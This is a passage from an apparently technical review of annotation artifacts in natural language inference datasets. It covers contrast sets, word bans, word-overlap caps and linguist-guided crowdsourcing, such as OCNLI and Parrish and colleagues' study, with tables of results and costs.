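"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" presents contrast sets for ten datasets. Most edits took one to three minutes each, so 1,000 would take about 17 to 50 hours. The paper's consistency score is a group score, which gives a model credit only if it gets the original and all its edits right. The table shows the five datasets with one edit per original, because it is easy to calculate what their scores would be if errors were independent.

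| Dataset and task | Original items | Edited items | Consistency | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, opinion of film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 79.0 |
| PERSPECTRUM, support for a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 77.4 |
| ROPES, applying a text to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 15.5 |
| MC-TACO, common sense about time | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 5.3 |
| UD English, sentence structure | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 | 29.8 |

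In four of the five datasets, the low consistency is close to what the two accuracies alone would produce. The exception is UD English, which requires a program to decide which word a phrase belongs to. The phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks" in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", but to "demanded" in "They demanded talks with great urgency". The program got both sentences right in only 17.3% of pairs, far below the expected 29.8%. Gardner and colleagues conclude that it mostly decided from the words "demanded talks with" and ignored what came after. Ordinary test sets would rarely reveal this, because they seldom contain the same three words with two different structures.

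The lower accuracy on edited items is harder to interpret, because edits can also make items more difficult. To check this, Gardner and colleagues answered items from four datasets themselves, with different people writing and answering the edits. They scored 0.4 to 3 points lower on the edited items than on the originals in three datasets, but almost 7 points lower on Quoref, a reading test on which the model lost 15. They did not run this check on DROP and MC-TACO, where models lost the most, about 25 points each. Some of the DROP edits deliberately added reasoning steps to the question, so part of the loss on DROP may be due to added difficulty.

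Experts can record what each edit changes, which helps locate a model's weaknesses. On DROP, the model scored 47.3 out of 100 on questions where they had changed the order of events and 67.5 on those where they had added reasoning steps. A high score on a contrast set is weaker evidence than a low one, though, since the experts may not have thought of the edits that would make the model fail.

### Habits of the people who edit

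Workers who edit examples fall into habits, just as workers who write them from scratch do. When workers changed a hypothesis from entailment to contradiction, "no" was among the ten words they inserted most often. Joshi and He found that adding the edits in Kaushik and colleagues' data made hypotheses with a negation word even more likely to be contradictions. Hypotheses that took nearly all their words from the premise also became more likely to be entailments, so the edits strengthened the word-overlap shortcut too.

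Models learned these patterns. Joshi and He tested models on MNLI items whose hypotheses contain a negation word but do not contradict the premise. A model trained on edited pairs scored 55.7%, compared with 63.3% for one trained on ordinary SNLI pairs. Huang and colleagues had earlier found a similar effect when they added "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which does not change the correct label. Their model did worse on this test when trained with the edits than when trained on the 1,700 originals alone.

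Edited texts may also be recognizable. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell original reviews from revised ones, and it was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Knowing that a review was revised doesn't reveal its label, because both groups contain equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. But as with the edited clipart scenes, a model could combine signs of editing with an artifact. If horror films usually get negative reviews, a revised review of a horror film is usually positive. For SNLI, BERT's accuracy stayed within about three points of always guessing the more common group, so short edits seem hard to detect.

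### Edits written by language models

Language models can now write edits in large numbers, so much of the work has moved from writing edits to checking them. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to damage the reasoning in research papers and tested whether automatic reviewers would notice. Annotators judged that 90.2% of the edits made the paper unsound, 91.3% were plausible and 79.4% were minimal. About one edit in ten therefore did not change the correct label, and a perfect reviewer would be wrongly marked as missing a flaw in those papers.

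The study also included harmless edits, such as changing American to British spelling or active sentences to passive ones. These help show whether a reviewer reacts to the damage or only to signs of editing. The control is imperfect because Phi-4 wrote the harmless edits and a different model wrote the damaging ones, and the two models may leave different traces.

Many studies skip human judges and measure validity with a label flip rate, the share of edits that change a model's prediction. *iFlip* (2026), which presents a method for improving edits through repeated feedback, defines it as

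label flip rate = (1/*N*) × number of items for which *M*(original) ≠ *M*(edited)

where *M* is the model's prediction and *N* the number of items. It measures how small the edits are by comparing the meaning of the two texts numerically, and how natural they sound by how predictable they are to GPT-2, an older language model. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the same kind of flip rate.

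This measure suits *iFlip*, whose edits are meant to explain a particular model's decisions. It is a poor check for benchmark items, because a model's prediction can change when the right answer doesn't, or stay the same when the right answer changes. For example, a small network that Kaushik and colleagues trained on original reviews got 79.3% of the originals and 55.7% of the revised reviews right. With two possible labels, its prediction changes only if it is right on both versions or wrong on both. It can be right on both for at most 55.7% of reviews and wrong on both for at most 20.7%, so its flip rate is at most 76.4%, even though people had checked all the revisions. Keeping only the edits that change the model's prediction would discard many valid ones, including those that expose its reliance on a shortcut.

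## Banning, rationing and requiring words

Workers who write or edit contradictions often use the same few words, such as "no", so a dataset builder can restrict those words. The builder collects a first batch of sentences, uses pointwise mutual information (PMI) to find the words that predict a label, and changes the instructions for the next batch. Writers may then have to avoid these words with that label, use them only occasionally, or use them in sentences with the other labels.

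### How each rule changes a clue

Suppose that the three NLI labels are equally common, and that a word occurs in a share *a* of the contradictions and a share *b* of all other hypotheses. Then

p(contradiction | word) = *a* / (*a* + 2*b*)

The word gives nothing away when this equals 1/3, which requires *a* = *b*.

Hu, Richardson and colleagues (2020) presented *OCNLI*, the first large NLI dataset written in Chinese. In the part they collected without limits on negators, a Chinese word for "no" occurred 750 times, 582 of them in contradictions. If each use is in a different sentence, *a* is about 14.6% and *b* about 2.1%. The table shows how different rules would affect this word if writers followed them exactly.

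| Rule | *a* | *b* | Share of uses in contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 14.6% | 2.1% | 78% |
| Half as many uses in contradictions | 7.3% | 2.1% | 63% |
| No uses in contradictions | 0% | 2.1% | 0% |
| More uses with the other labels | 14.6% | 14.6% | 33% |

Halving the word's uses still leaves a strong clue, because it was seven times as common in contradictions as elsewhere. Banning it only from contradictions creates a new clue, since any hypothesis with the word must then be entailed or neutral. Gururangan and colleagues warned that deleting items can have the same effect. Banning the word for all three labels avoids this, but then the dataset can't test whether a model understands it.

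### Four sets of instructions for a Chinese dataset

Hu and colleagues hired 145 university students, all native speakers of Chinese who were studying Chinese or another language. The students wrote about 56,500 pairs under four sets of instructions:

- **One per label:** one hypothesis for each label, as in MNLI.
- **Three per label:** three hypotheses for each label, in the hope that writers would move on from the easiest ideas.
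- **Encouraged:** three per label, with a request for variety and for contradictions without negators. Writers who met these criteria earned a bonus.
- **Limited:** three per label, with a negator in at most one of the three contradictions. Hu and colleagues added examples of contradictions without negators, checked the work at random and paid less for violations.

All four also told writers not to let a hypothesis overlap with its premise by more than 70%.

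The next table lists the three words with the highest PMI in each set. The percentage is the share of a word's uses that have the label it predicts, which is contradiction for every word except "at least". Both of the common Chinese words for "only" are in the list for the last set.

| Instructions | Pairs | Words that best predict a label |
|---|---|---|
| One per label | 11,986 | "any" (97%), "no" (78%), "not related" (93%) |
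| Three per label | 12,328 | "any" (94%), "no" (79%), "ever" (91%) |
| Encouraged | 16,584 | "any" (93%), "ever" (96%), "at least" (entailment, 89%) |
| Limited | 15,627 | "at least" (entailment, 95%), "only" (83%), "only" (74%) |

Writers asked for three hypotheses still used negation. Hu and colleagues found that this request made labels easier to guess from the hypotheses, and that negators stood out in the contradictions, so they tried the other two sets of instructions. Encouragement removed "no" from the top three words, but "any" and "ever" mostly occur with a negation, so many writers were probably still negating the premise.

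The limit removed the negators and these companion words from the top three, and "only" took their place. One word for "only" was used 216 times, 179 of them in contradictions, which makes it a slightly more reliable clue than "no" had been. It was also less common. The two words for "only" together occurred at most 496 times, or about three times per hundred hypotheses, compared with seven per hundred for "no" in the set with three hypotheses per label.

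The replacement may have come from the instructions, which gave three examples of false sentences for the premise that John had won his company's swimming competition. Two contained a negation, and the third was that John's company only holds table tennis competitions. A writer who had used up the one permitted negator could copy the pattern of the third. Hu and colleagues did not test whether the example had this effect, but Gururangan and colleagues found that SNLI's hypotheses resembled the example given to its writers.

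### Harder for other models, but no less revealing

Hu and colleagues compared the four sets by training models on a Chinese machine translation of MNLI and testing them on pairs whose labels other annotators had checked. These models received both sentences of each pair.

| Percent correct | One per label | Three per label | Encouraged | Limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 77.3 | 73.6 | 68.6 | 65.8 |
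| RoBERTa | 78.9 | 77.3 | 71.3 | 70.8 |

The limited set was the hardest for both models. Wrong labels explain little of this, because the annotators' majority label matched the writer's for 88.2% of the limited set and 89.8% of the first set. The largest drop in accuracy came with encouragement. The limit lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by only another half a point, which is too small to mean much with 3,000 pairs in each set.

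A hypothesis-only RoBERTa trained on OCNLI still got 65.0% of the test set right, compared with 62.0% for MNLI. Always guessing the most common label scores 38.1% on OCNLI and about 35% on MNLI, so reading the hypothesis adds about 27 points in both. Adding the premise raised RoBERTa's accuracy on OCNLI by only 13 points, to 78.2%.

The two results are compatible. A model trained on translated MNLI learns MNLI's clues, such as negators, which work less well when writers avoid them. A hypothesis-only model trained on OCNLI can learn whatever clues its writers used instead. The first test therefore shows that the instructions weakened a known shortcut, and the second shows that labels could still be predicted from the hypotheses alone about as well as in MNLI.

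Hu and colleagues trained on a mix of all four sets of instructions and give no separate hypothesis-only scores for them, so the 65.0% does not show how much each set helped. The test set came only from the encouraged and limited sets, so the score does apply to hypotheses written under instructions to avoid negators. They also report scores of 64.0%, 65.6% and 65.5% for the first, second and third hypotheses a writer produced for a label, so the label was as easy to predict from the later hypotheses as from the first.

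The result looks weaker still when compared with a dataset that didn't limit negators. For *IndoNLI* (Mahendra, Aji and colleagues, 2021), 27 students wrote two hypotheses per label about Indonesian texts, with instructions that mentioned adding negation words as one possible strategy. The most frequent negator occurred 2,905 times, 80% of them in contradictions. Yet the best hypothesis-only model scored 59.8% on the students' test items, 23 points above always guessing the most common label, which is a slightly smaller gain than on OCNLI. OCNLI had about five times as much training data, which may have helped its model find more clues.

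### Asking writers to aim for something else

Mahendra and colleagues also wrote a second test set themselves. They tagged each hypothesis with the kinds of reasoning it required, such as arithmetic or understanding an idiom, and tried to cover the kinds fairly evenly. They did not ban negation, but only 62% of the uses of the same negator were in contradictions. The hypothesis-only score fell to 46.0%. Part of that drop may have occurred because the model had trained only on the students' hypotheses and could not learn the experts' habits.

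The guidelines for *KLUE* (2021), a Korean benchmark, also offered writers alternatives, such as using synonyms or antonyms, swapping the subject and object, or changing an active sentence to a passive one. These give a writer who must avoid "no" other options, but if many writers follow the same suggestion, it could become an artifact itself.

A simple request can reduce negation in a small dataset. In *XNLIeu*, Heredia, Etxaniz and colleagues (2024) asked native Basque speakers to be creative and to avoid known artifacts, including negation in contradictions. The Basque word for "no" made up 0.45% of the words in their contradictions and 0.37% of those in their neutral hypotheses, compared with 1.61% and 0.33% in a Basque translation of an English dataset. The new set has only 207 contradictions, so 0.45% is eight or nine uses of the word.

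The new contradictions were also longer than the other hypotheses, averaging 9.9 words against 9.4 for neutral and 9.0 for entailed ones. In the translated data, the neutral hypotheses were the longest. The contradictions' extra length could be chance in such a small set, but contradicting a sentence without saying "no" may take more words, which would replace a word clue with a length clue.

### Making writers use a word

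Han, Kim and Oh (2020), in *Reducing Annotation Artifacts in Crowdsourcing Datasets for Natural Language Processing*, tried to balance words by adding them where they were missing. They recruited three groups of 15 crowdworkers. Each worker got the same 15 premises from SNLI and wrote 45 hypotheses, one per label for each premise.

The first group wrote freely. The second had to include a particular word in each hypothesis. From the words that workers had used more than ten times so far, a program picked the one with the lowest PMI for the hypothesis's label. If "not" was rare in neutral hypotheses, for example, a worker writing a neutral hypothesis might have to use it. The third group could choose one of the five words with the lowest PMI.

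Han and colleagues then trained a hypothesis-only model on each group's sentences and measured how far its accuracy exceeded random guessing. In a master's thesis with the same title, Han (2021) also reports how other annotators judged the hypotheses. A hypothesis counted as "unusable" if it did not fit the premise or if fewer than three of its five labels agreed.

| | No required word | One required word | Choice of five words |
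|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis-only accuracy above chance, in points | 18.91 | 9.71 | 11.06 |
| Mean time for 45 sentences | 23 min 35 s | 53 min 15 s | 38 min 30 s |
| Extra time per sentence | | 39.6 s | 19.9 s |
| Majority label matched the writer's | 88.0% | 80.1% | 80.9% |
| Unusable hypotheses | 4.7% | 9.8% | 12.0% |

The required word roughly halved the model's advantage but more than doubled the writing time. Workers in the second group earned $6 instead of $5, so their hourly pay fell from $12.57 to $6.76. Paying them the first group's hourly rate would have cost about $11 per worker. Four of the 15 commented that it sometimes felt impossible to write a sentence with the required word. Entailments were the hardest to write. Each group wrote 225 hypotheses per label, but annotators judged only 153 of all the second group's hypotheses to be entailments, compared with 210 of the first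 group's. They judged 284 of the second group's to be neutral, compared with 234 of the first group's.

In their abstract, Han and colleagues describe the method as telling workers not to use a word, although workers in the experiment had to include one. They also report that it took 19.7 extra seconds per task and produced a reduction of 9.2 points. The group with one required word had that reduction, but its members needed about 40 extra seconds per sentence. The 19.7 seconds is close to the extra time for the group with five choices, which had a reduction of 7.9 points.

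The size of the benefit is uncertain because one worker can change the results in a group of 15. One participant used "may" in 14 neutral hypotheses, so the program required "may" in entailments and contradictions. The model's advantage was also larger for the group without required words than for a sample of SNLI of the same size, where it was 14.01 points. With one required word, the advantage was only about four points lower than in that sample.

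Han and colleagues report that the difference between the first two groups is statistically significant. But their test treats 100 random splits of the same sentences as independent measurements, so it is weak evidence of what another 15 workers would write. Less clear labels may also have contributed, since a hypothesis-only model can't predict a partly arbitrary label, but they are unlikely to be the main reason. If a tenth of the labels were random, the model's advantage would shrink by about a tenth rather than by half.

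Some of the original clues remained. A model trained on the first group's sentences still beat chance by 7.56 points on the second group's. New clues probably appeared too, because a model trained on the second group's sentences beat chance by 9.98 points on the third group's but by only 6.72 on the first group's.

Han reports that workers who had to write an entailment with an unsuitable word sometimes denied that some irrelevant thing was present or had happened. For a premise about a man crossing the street, a worker who had to use "car" could write that the man is not in a car. This makes "not" more common in entailments, as intended, but "not" combined with an object unrelated to the scene could then become a sign of entailment.

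### What writers use instead

When the aim is variety, banning words can be useful even if writers just find substitutes. The ESP game, an early online game in which two players had to agree on a label for an image, banned labels from earlier players. Larson, Zheng and colleagues (2020) extended this idea to whole sentences in *Iterative Feature Mining for Constraint-Based Data Collection to Increase Data Diversity*. They collected different ways of making the same request to a computer assistant, such as asking for a bank's phone number. After each round, they trained a simple classifier to recognize the requests from their words and banned the words it relied on most.

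Workers asking for a bank's phone number were first banned from using "number", "call" and "contact". They wrote sentences like "how do i reach my bank by phone", so the next round also banned "phone" and "reach", along with "connect". Workers then asked how to "ring" the bank or get it "on the line". When "checks" was banned, one worker used the spelling "cheques" to order them.

These substitutions made the data more varied. BERT trained on data collected with bans got 97.6% of such requests right, compared with 83.6% after training on ordinary data, and it did about equally well on ordinary requests. Larson and colleagues noticed that the sentences sometimes became odder as more words were banned, and suggested that banning two might be enough.

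A word like "call" is also a legitimate clue to what a user wants, so a model should learn it together with its synonyms. In NLI, a model should not be able to predict the label from "no" or "only" without the premise. Updating the list after every round, automatically or with linguists' help, can catch a replacement word once it becomes common. But a hypothesis-only model can combine many weak clues, including some that no list of single words contains.

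Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, searched SNLI for patterns of up to three words, with gaps allowed between them. "Video games", for example, occurred with the contradiction label 85.2% of the time. A hypothesis-only classifier that used these patterns scored 64.4%, compared with 60.2% for one that used only single words. When Liu and colleagues removed every training item containing a pattern that occurred with one label more than half the time, only 4.0% of the items were left. Half is a low threshold when chance is a third, but even a threshold of 80% removed about a third of the items. A ban on all such patterns would rule out a large part of what people naturally write about these premises.

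When language models write the hypotheses, a few words may account for much more of the problem. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* found that "swimming" occurred in about a third of GPT-4's contradictions, usually as "swimming in a pool". A simple classifier using only ten words correctly labeled over 60% of the hypotheses from each of three language models, but on SNLI a ten-word classifier barely beat guessing the most common label.

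Banning words is also easier with a language model, because it takes only an extra sentence in the prompt. *ChatGPT to Replace Crowdsourcing of Paraphrases for Intent Classification* (2023) repeated Larson and colleagues' procedure this way, with three banned words in the second round and six in the third. ChatGPT's paraphrases were more varied than the crowdworkers', and models trained on them were about as robust. For NLI, a ban on "swimming" might lead GPT-4 to spread its contradictions over many activities, or to overuse another one. Mistral, a smaller model given the same instructions as GPT-4, wrote "sitting on a bench" more than 10,000 times.

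## Limits on word overlap, tested with linguists in the loop

Bans on single words don't limit word overlap, because that clue depends on how much of the premise a hypothesis repeats, whatever the words are. Dataset builders can instead cap the share of words that a hypothesis may repeat. They can also forbid writers to reuse any of the premise's content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs). Some have also asked for hypotheses built only from the premise's content words.

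High word overlap with the premise predicts the label only when it is correlated with entailment. If writers also build contradictions and neutral sentences from the premise's own words, high overlap no longer predicts one label, so requiring it need not conflict with the other two rules.

### Low overlap is a clue too

Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, trained two language models on MNLI and tested them on SNLI pairs sorted by overlap. They merged neutral and contradictory pairs into one "not entailed" group. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

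| Share of the hypothesis's words found in the premise | BERT, entailed | BERT, not entailed | RoBERTa, entailed | RoBERTa, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7 | 13.3 | 99.7 | 17.6 |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9 | 83.0 | 95.9 | 92.7 |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2 | 91.9 | 85.8 | 90.2 |
| Above 0% and under 20% | 55.5 | 96.7 | 68.6 | 96.0 |
| None | 61.6 | 95.2 | 77.2 | 93.6 |

The models make the familiar mistake of taking overlap for entailment almost only when every word in the hypothesis also appears in the premise. When overlap is low, they make the opposite mistake and reject many true hypotheses. One example is the premise "Several young people sit at a table playing poker" with the hypothesis "Youthful Human beings are gathered around a flat surface to play a card game". Such entailments are also harder to recognize, because here a model has to know that poker is a card game,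 so bias may not explain the whole gap.

Rajaee and colleagues also tried three training methods meant to reduce model bias. These helped on examples with full overlap but did almost nothing on those with low overlap. BERT showed no bias toward either label before training on NLI examples, and a few examples were enough to create one. Balancing overlap across labels in those examples partly prevented this, which is some direct evidence that dataset builders should balance overlap during collection.

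### Why a rule for one label backfires

The next table uses invented numbers to compare four rules. Each row has 100 hypotheses per label, sorted into high and low overlap. The last column is the best score a model could get using only whether the overlap was high or low.

| Rule | Entailed, high overlap | Neutral, high overlap | Contradictory, high overlap | Best score from overlap alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
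| No rule | 60 | 20 | 40 | 47% |
| High overlap banned in entailments | 0 | 20 | 40 | 47% |
| High overlap banned for all labels | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33% |
| High overlap banned in half of each label, required in the other half | 50 | 50 | 50 | 33% |

Without a rule, the best guess is entailment for high-overlap hypotheses (right for 60 of 120) and neutral for the rest (80 of 180), which gets 140 of 300 right, or 47%. Once writers avoid high overlap in entailments, the best guess becomes contradiction for high overlap (40 of 60) and entailment for low overlap (100 of 240). That again gets 140 of 300 right, so overlap predicts the label as well as before, but high overlap now suggests contradiction instead of entailment.

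Banning high word overlap for every label stops overlap from being a clue to the label, but it leaves no high-overlap pairs for training or testing a model. Requiring high overlap for some pairs and banning it for others within each label avoids both problems, as long as writers follow these instructions equally often for every label.

Applying the same cap on word overlap to all labels only excludes the examples with the most overlap. Under a 70% cap, entailments could still average 60% overlap and neutral hypotheses 30%, and a model could use that difference to predict the label.

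### A 70% cap in Chinese

All four sets of instructions for OCNLI capped a hypothesis's overlap with its premise at 70%, so Hu and colleagues had no uncapped set for comparison. They also did not at first measure how much the remaining overlap hinted at the label, because that required new Chinese test sets.

In a follow-up study, *Investigating Transfer Learning in Multilingual Pre-trained Language Models*, Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) searched OCNLI for hypotheses made up entirely of words from the premise. They found 1,208 such pairs, about 2% of the dataset, and 944 of them are entailments. When they also counted hypotheses that repeat an unbroken stretch of the premise, the share of entailments was 79.5%.

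If the 70% cap refers to the hypothesis's words, writers who followed it should have produced no such pairs. Some writers may have ignored the cap, and others may have taken it to mean 70% of the premise's words. A six-word hypothesis copied entirely from a twenty-word premise uses only 30% of the premise's words. Anyone setting a cap therefore has to specify which sentence the percentage refers to, and a program could check each hypothesis before accepting it.

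MNLI, whose writers had no cap, has proportionally fewer pairs with full overlap. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,419, about 0.6% of its training items, though 89% of those pairs are entailments. The comparison is rough because the Chinese count depends on how a program splits the text into words. Still, it is no evidence that the cap made full overlap rare.

The follow-up also included a Chinese version of HANS, the test set of misleading high-overlap pairs. On the items where the overlap rule gives the wrong answer, RoBERTa scored 60.9% after training on OCNLI. It scored 30.3% after training on an equally large sample of machine-translated MNLI, and 45.8% after training on the full translation, which is about eight times as large. The cap may have contributed to OCNLI's advantage, but so may its more natural Chinese, since native speakers wrote it. For XLM-R, a multilingual model, the advantage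 over the full translation was only about six points.

### Experts who reuse fewer words

Expert writers can lower overlap without a numerical limit, as Mahendra and colleagues did in the Indonesian test set they wrote themselves. The table compares that set with their students' test set, showing how many of the hypotheses' words were new (absent from the premise) and how well XLM-R did on each label after training on the students' items.

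| Percent | New words, students | New words, experts | Model accuracy, students' items | Model accuracy, experts' items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 16.7 | 30.0 | 81.4 | 56.6 |
| Contradiction | 25.0 | 28.6 | 82.7 | 63.3 |
| Neutral | 37.5 | 46.2 | 83.1 | 90.1 |

In the experts' items, entailments no longer have fewer new words than contradictions. Neutral hypotheses still have the most, probably because adding detail that isn't in the premise takes new words.

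The accuracies fit the bias that Rajaee and colleagues describe. A model that learned from the students' items to associate many new words with "neutral" would get most neutral items right and miss many of the experts' entailments. But the experts' items also required harder reasoning, and Mahendra and colleagues did not separate the two effects.

### Linguists who direct the crowdworkers

Experts can write only so many items, so Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, had linguists direct crowdworkers instead. They ran three versions of the same writing task side by side:

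- **Baseline:** 37 workers wrote sentences as in MNLI, without any help from linguists.
- **Linguists:** 30 workers got new restrictions and challenges after each round.
- **Linguists and chatroom:** 32 workers got the same restrictions and challenges, and could also talk to the linguists on the messaging platform Slack.

All workers first took a writing test, and Parrish and colleagues matched the groups on the results. Each worker belonged to only one group.

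The study had five one-week rounds. In every round, each group wrote a true, a possible and a false sentence for each of 1,167 premises from *Slate* magazine, producing about 3,500 items. Workers then gave 500 of these items four new labels each. The relabeled items served as test data and the other 3,000 as training data.

After each round, five researchers with graduate training in syntax and semantics looked for artifacts in the new data. They read the sentences, calculated the PMI of each word with each label, and trained RoBERTa on everything collected so far. They tested this model on HANS and other challenge sets, and trained a second version on the hypotheses alone. They used the results to write the rules for the next round.

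Word bans were compulsory from the second round on. The linguists picked five to seven words after each round from those with high PMI. By the last round, the lists looked like this:

| Label | Words that workers could not use |
|---|---|
| Entailment | there, can, may, might, some, people |
| Neutral | often, several, many, most, some, other, will |
| Contradiction | any, never, no, nothing, not, only, always, all |

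The list for contradictions includes "only", which had replaced negators as a clue to contradiction in OCNLI. Separate lists for each label can create new clues. In the second round, the linguists countered this by paying workers to use a word banned for a different label. For the premise "Inflation is supposed to be a deadly poison, not a useful medicine", one worker wrote the entailment "Inflation is not supposed to be a useful medicine". Later rounds did not repeat this offer.

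It was one of twelve optional challenges, each worth $0.05 to $0.10 per sentence. Every task showed one of them, chosen at random. Some asked for a particular kind of wording or grammar, such as an antonym, a relative clause, or two noun phrases from the premise in reverse order. Others asked workers to rely on background knowledge. In rounds four and five, two of the challenges concerned overlap:

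- **No overlap:** the hypothesis uses none of the premise's content words. For "and she doesn't floss while driving", a worker wrote the neutral sentence "The woman has an automated car".
- **All overlap:** the hypothesis uses only content words from the premise, though workers could change their grammatical form and add function words such as "the" or "of". For "News argues that most of America's 93 million volunteers aren't doing much good", a worker wrote the entailment "News argues that volunteers aren't doing much good".

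The second example is the kind of item that creates the overlap clue, so "All overlap" helps only if workers also use it for neutral and contradictory sentences. For "No overlap", the linguists tried to balance the labels by offering a bonus of $0.10 for an entailment and $0.05 for the other two labels, because restating a premise without its content words is harder. Parrish and colleagues report how often workers tried each challenge but not for which labels, so it is unclear whether the higher bonus was enough.

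### Few workers took up the overlap challenges

Workers in the linguist group attempted "No overlap" in 29.2% of the cases where they saw it, and "All overlap" in 21.8%. In the chatroom group, the rates were 22.3% and 30.4%.

At these rates, workers attempted one of the two overlap challenges in only about 6% of all the items that a group wrote over the five rounds. This assumes that each of the four challenges in round four, and each of the three in round five, appeared equally often within its round. Some of those attempts will have failed, so the study tests only light use of overlap rules and cannot show what a compulsory rule would do.

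More than half of the workers in the two groups said in a survey that they would have tried more challenges for higher pay. Parrish and colleagues recommend bonuses of at least 15% of the base pay, which rose from $1.00 to $1.20 per task during the study.

### What changed in the data

Parrish and colleagues measured the overlap clue by training a simple classifier on each item's word overlap alone. The table compares its results with other measures of the three datasets. The two rows on a RoBERTa model trained only on MNLI come from an earlier version of the study.

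| | Baseline | Linguists | Linguists and chatroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap-only classifier, points above guessing the most common label | 9.52 | 8.06 | 6.88 |
| MNLI-trained model on round one, percent correct | 84 | 82 | 86 |
| MNLI-trained model on all five rounds, percent correct | 87 | 82 | 84 |
| Items whose label other workers confirmed | 93.7% | 89.8% | 91.4% |
| Cost per item, including experts' time | $0.378 | $0.496 | $0.599 |

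The overlap clue was 15% weaker in the linguist group than in the baseline and 28% weaker in the chatroom group. It is unclear how much of this came from the rules, because the two groups with linguists had the same rules but differed by 1.18 points, almost as much as the 1.46 points between the linguist group and the baseline. Differences of this size may reflect who was in each group.

The test items became harder relative to the baseline. After five rounds, the MNLI-trained model scored five points lower on the linguist group's items than on the baseline's, but it had already scored two points lower in round one, before any rule applied. The change is clearer in the chatroom group, whose items started two points easier than the baseline's and ended three points harder. Each figure covers all the rounds so far, so the change within the later rounds was probably larger.

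Hypothesis-only models stayed above chance in all three groups and improved as the training data grew, but they improved less in the groups with linguists. This difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049), though it was clearer for models first trained on MNLI (p < 0.001). Over the rounds, the average PMI between words and labels rose in the baseline data and fell in the other two datasets.

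Parrish and colleagues calculated the uncertainty of their results by retraining each model ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the data each time. They sorted the data by worker first, so each run left out most or all of the sentences from one or a few workers. This is a useful way to check how much individual workers affected the results, and it showed that they had a large effect. One or two workers may have caused the large swings in the chatroom group's last round. However, the runs are not independent, as with Han and colleagues' random splits.

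### What changed in the trained models

In rounds four and five, after the overlap challenges had begun, models trained on the linguists' data did better than the baseline models on the HANS items where high word overlap is misleading. The difference was significant only for models that were first trained on MNLI. The gains seemed larger for models trained on the new data alone, but they varied more with the choice of workers.

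The timing suggests that the overlap challenges helped, but the other rules may have contributed. An earlier challenge had paid workers to reverse the order of two noun phrases, which is close to the swap used in many HANS items. Models can also get better at HANS without seeing more items of the HANS type. Rajaee and colleagues improved BERT's HANS score with extra training on 66,000 MNLI items that a simpler model had failed to learn or had forgotten, and the improvement hardly changed when they removed all the full-overlap non-entailments from this set.

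The gains did not carry over to other datasets. Parrish and colleagues found little difference between the three groups when they tested the models on MNLI items from other genres and on Adversarial NLI, whose writers had tried to fool a model. They also saw no clear effect of the protocols on a set of diagnostic questions about logic, word meaning, sentence structure and world knowledge. The rules made the data harder to solve with known shortcuts, but there is no evidence that they made it better for teaching inference in general.

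The chatroom had no measurable benefit. Only about half the workers in that group used it, despite bonuses of up to $10 per round for taking an active part, and the number of active users fell from 23 in the first round to 16 in the fourth.

### The costs in agreement and expert time

Workers agreed less about the labels of items written under the linguists' rules. Parrish and colleagues first reported a kappa of 0.71 for the baseline and 0.64 and 0.63 for the two sets written under the rules. They later reported Krippendorff's alphas of 0.709, 0.655 and 0.640. On both scales, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Parrish and colleagues suggest that the harder sentences were also harder to label. Wrong or ambiguous labels are unlikely to explain the lower model scores, since the test sets included only items with a majority label.

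The bonuses for challenges added 4.1% to the average cost of an item, but expert time was far more expensive. The linguists spent 10 to 12 hours a week on analysis and new rules, while supervising the baseline took about one hour a week. The chatroom took another 8 to 10 hours. At $40 an hour, an item cost 31.2% more with linguists than in the baseline, and 58.5% more with linguists and a chatroom.

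These percentages depend heavily on the size of the rounds. Eleven hours at $40 an hour cost $440, or about 13 cents for each of 3,500 items. If the same analysis were enough for a round of 35,000 items, it would add just over one cent to the cost of each. Answering questions and giving feedback would take longer with more workers, but finding high-PMI words and writing new rules should not.

The rules do not seem to have discouraged workers. About 85% of the linguist group rated the task as more enjoyable than typical work on the same platform, compared with 68% of the baseline group.

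### An overlap rule in a prompt

When a language model writes the items, a limit on word overlap adds one line to the prompt. *SEA-NLI* used GPT-5.2 to write 2,160 items about the cultures of eight Southeast Asian countries, and native speakers checked them. In one example, the premise is that Dan bought a Golden Pillow from a Thai fruit stall, and the hypothesis is that Dan bought a bedding item. The hypothesis contradicts the premise because Golden Pillow is a variety of durian.

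The prompt forbade high overlap only for entailments, which could have reversed the clue, as in the invented example. GPT-5.2 did not follow the rule closely enough for that to happen. In the finished dataset, entailments still have the highest overlap with their premises (0.41), followed by contradictions (0.34) and neutral hypotheses (0.30). Overlap here is the number of words the two sentences share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two together.

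The builders then had GPT-5.2 rewrite every item that either of two models could solve. Items that passed without a rewrite form the "normal" part of the dataset, and rewritten items form the "hard" part. To measure how well word overlap still predicted the label, they used a fixed rule that predicts entailment for the highest overlap, contradiction for the middle and neutral for the lowest. A similar rule for length predicts entailment for the longest hypothesis and neutral for the shortest. Both rules are scored by F1, which combines the share of a rule's predictions that are right with the share of each label's items that it finds.

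| F1 score in percent | Before filtering | Normal part | Hard part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap rule | 56.95 | 54.09 | 39.66 |
| Length rule | 51.02 | 39.02 | 54.04 |

Filtering barely weakened the overlap clue in the normal part. The overlap rule still scores 54%, while random guessing would score about 33%. One likely reason is that one of the two filtering models is a simple classifier that adds up a separate weight for each word. It cannot detect overlap because it cannot compare the premise with the hypothesis.

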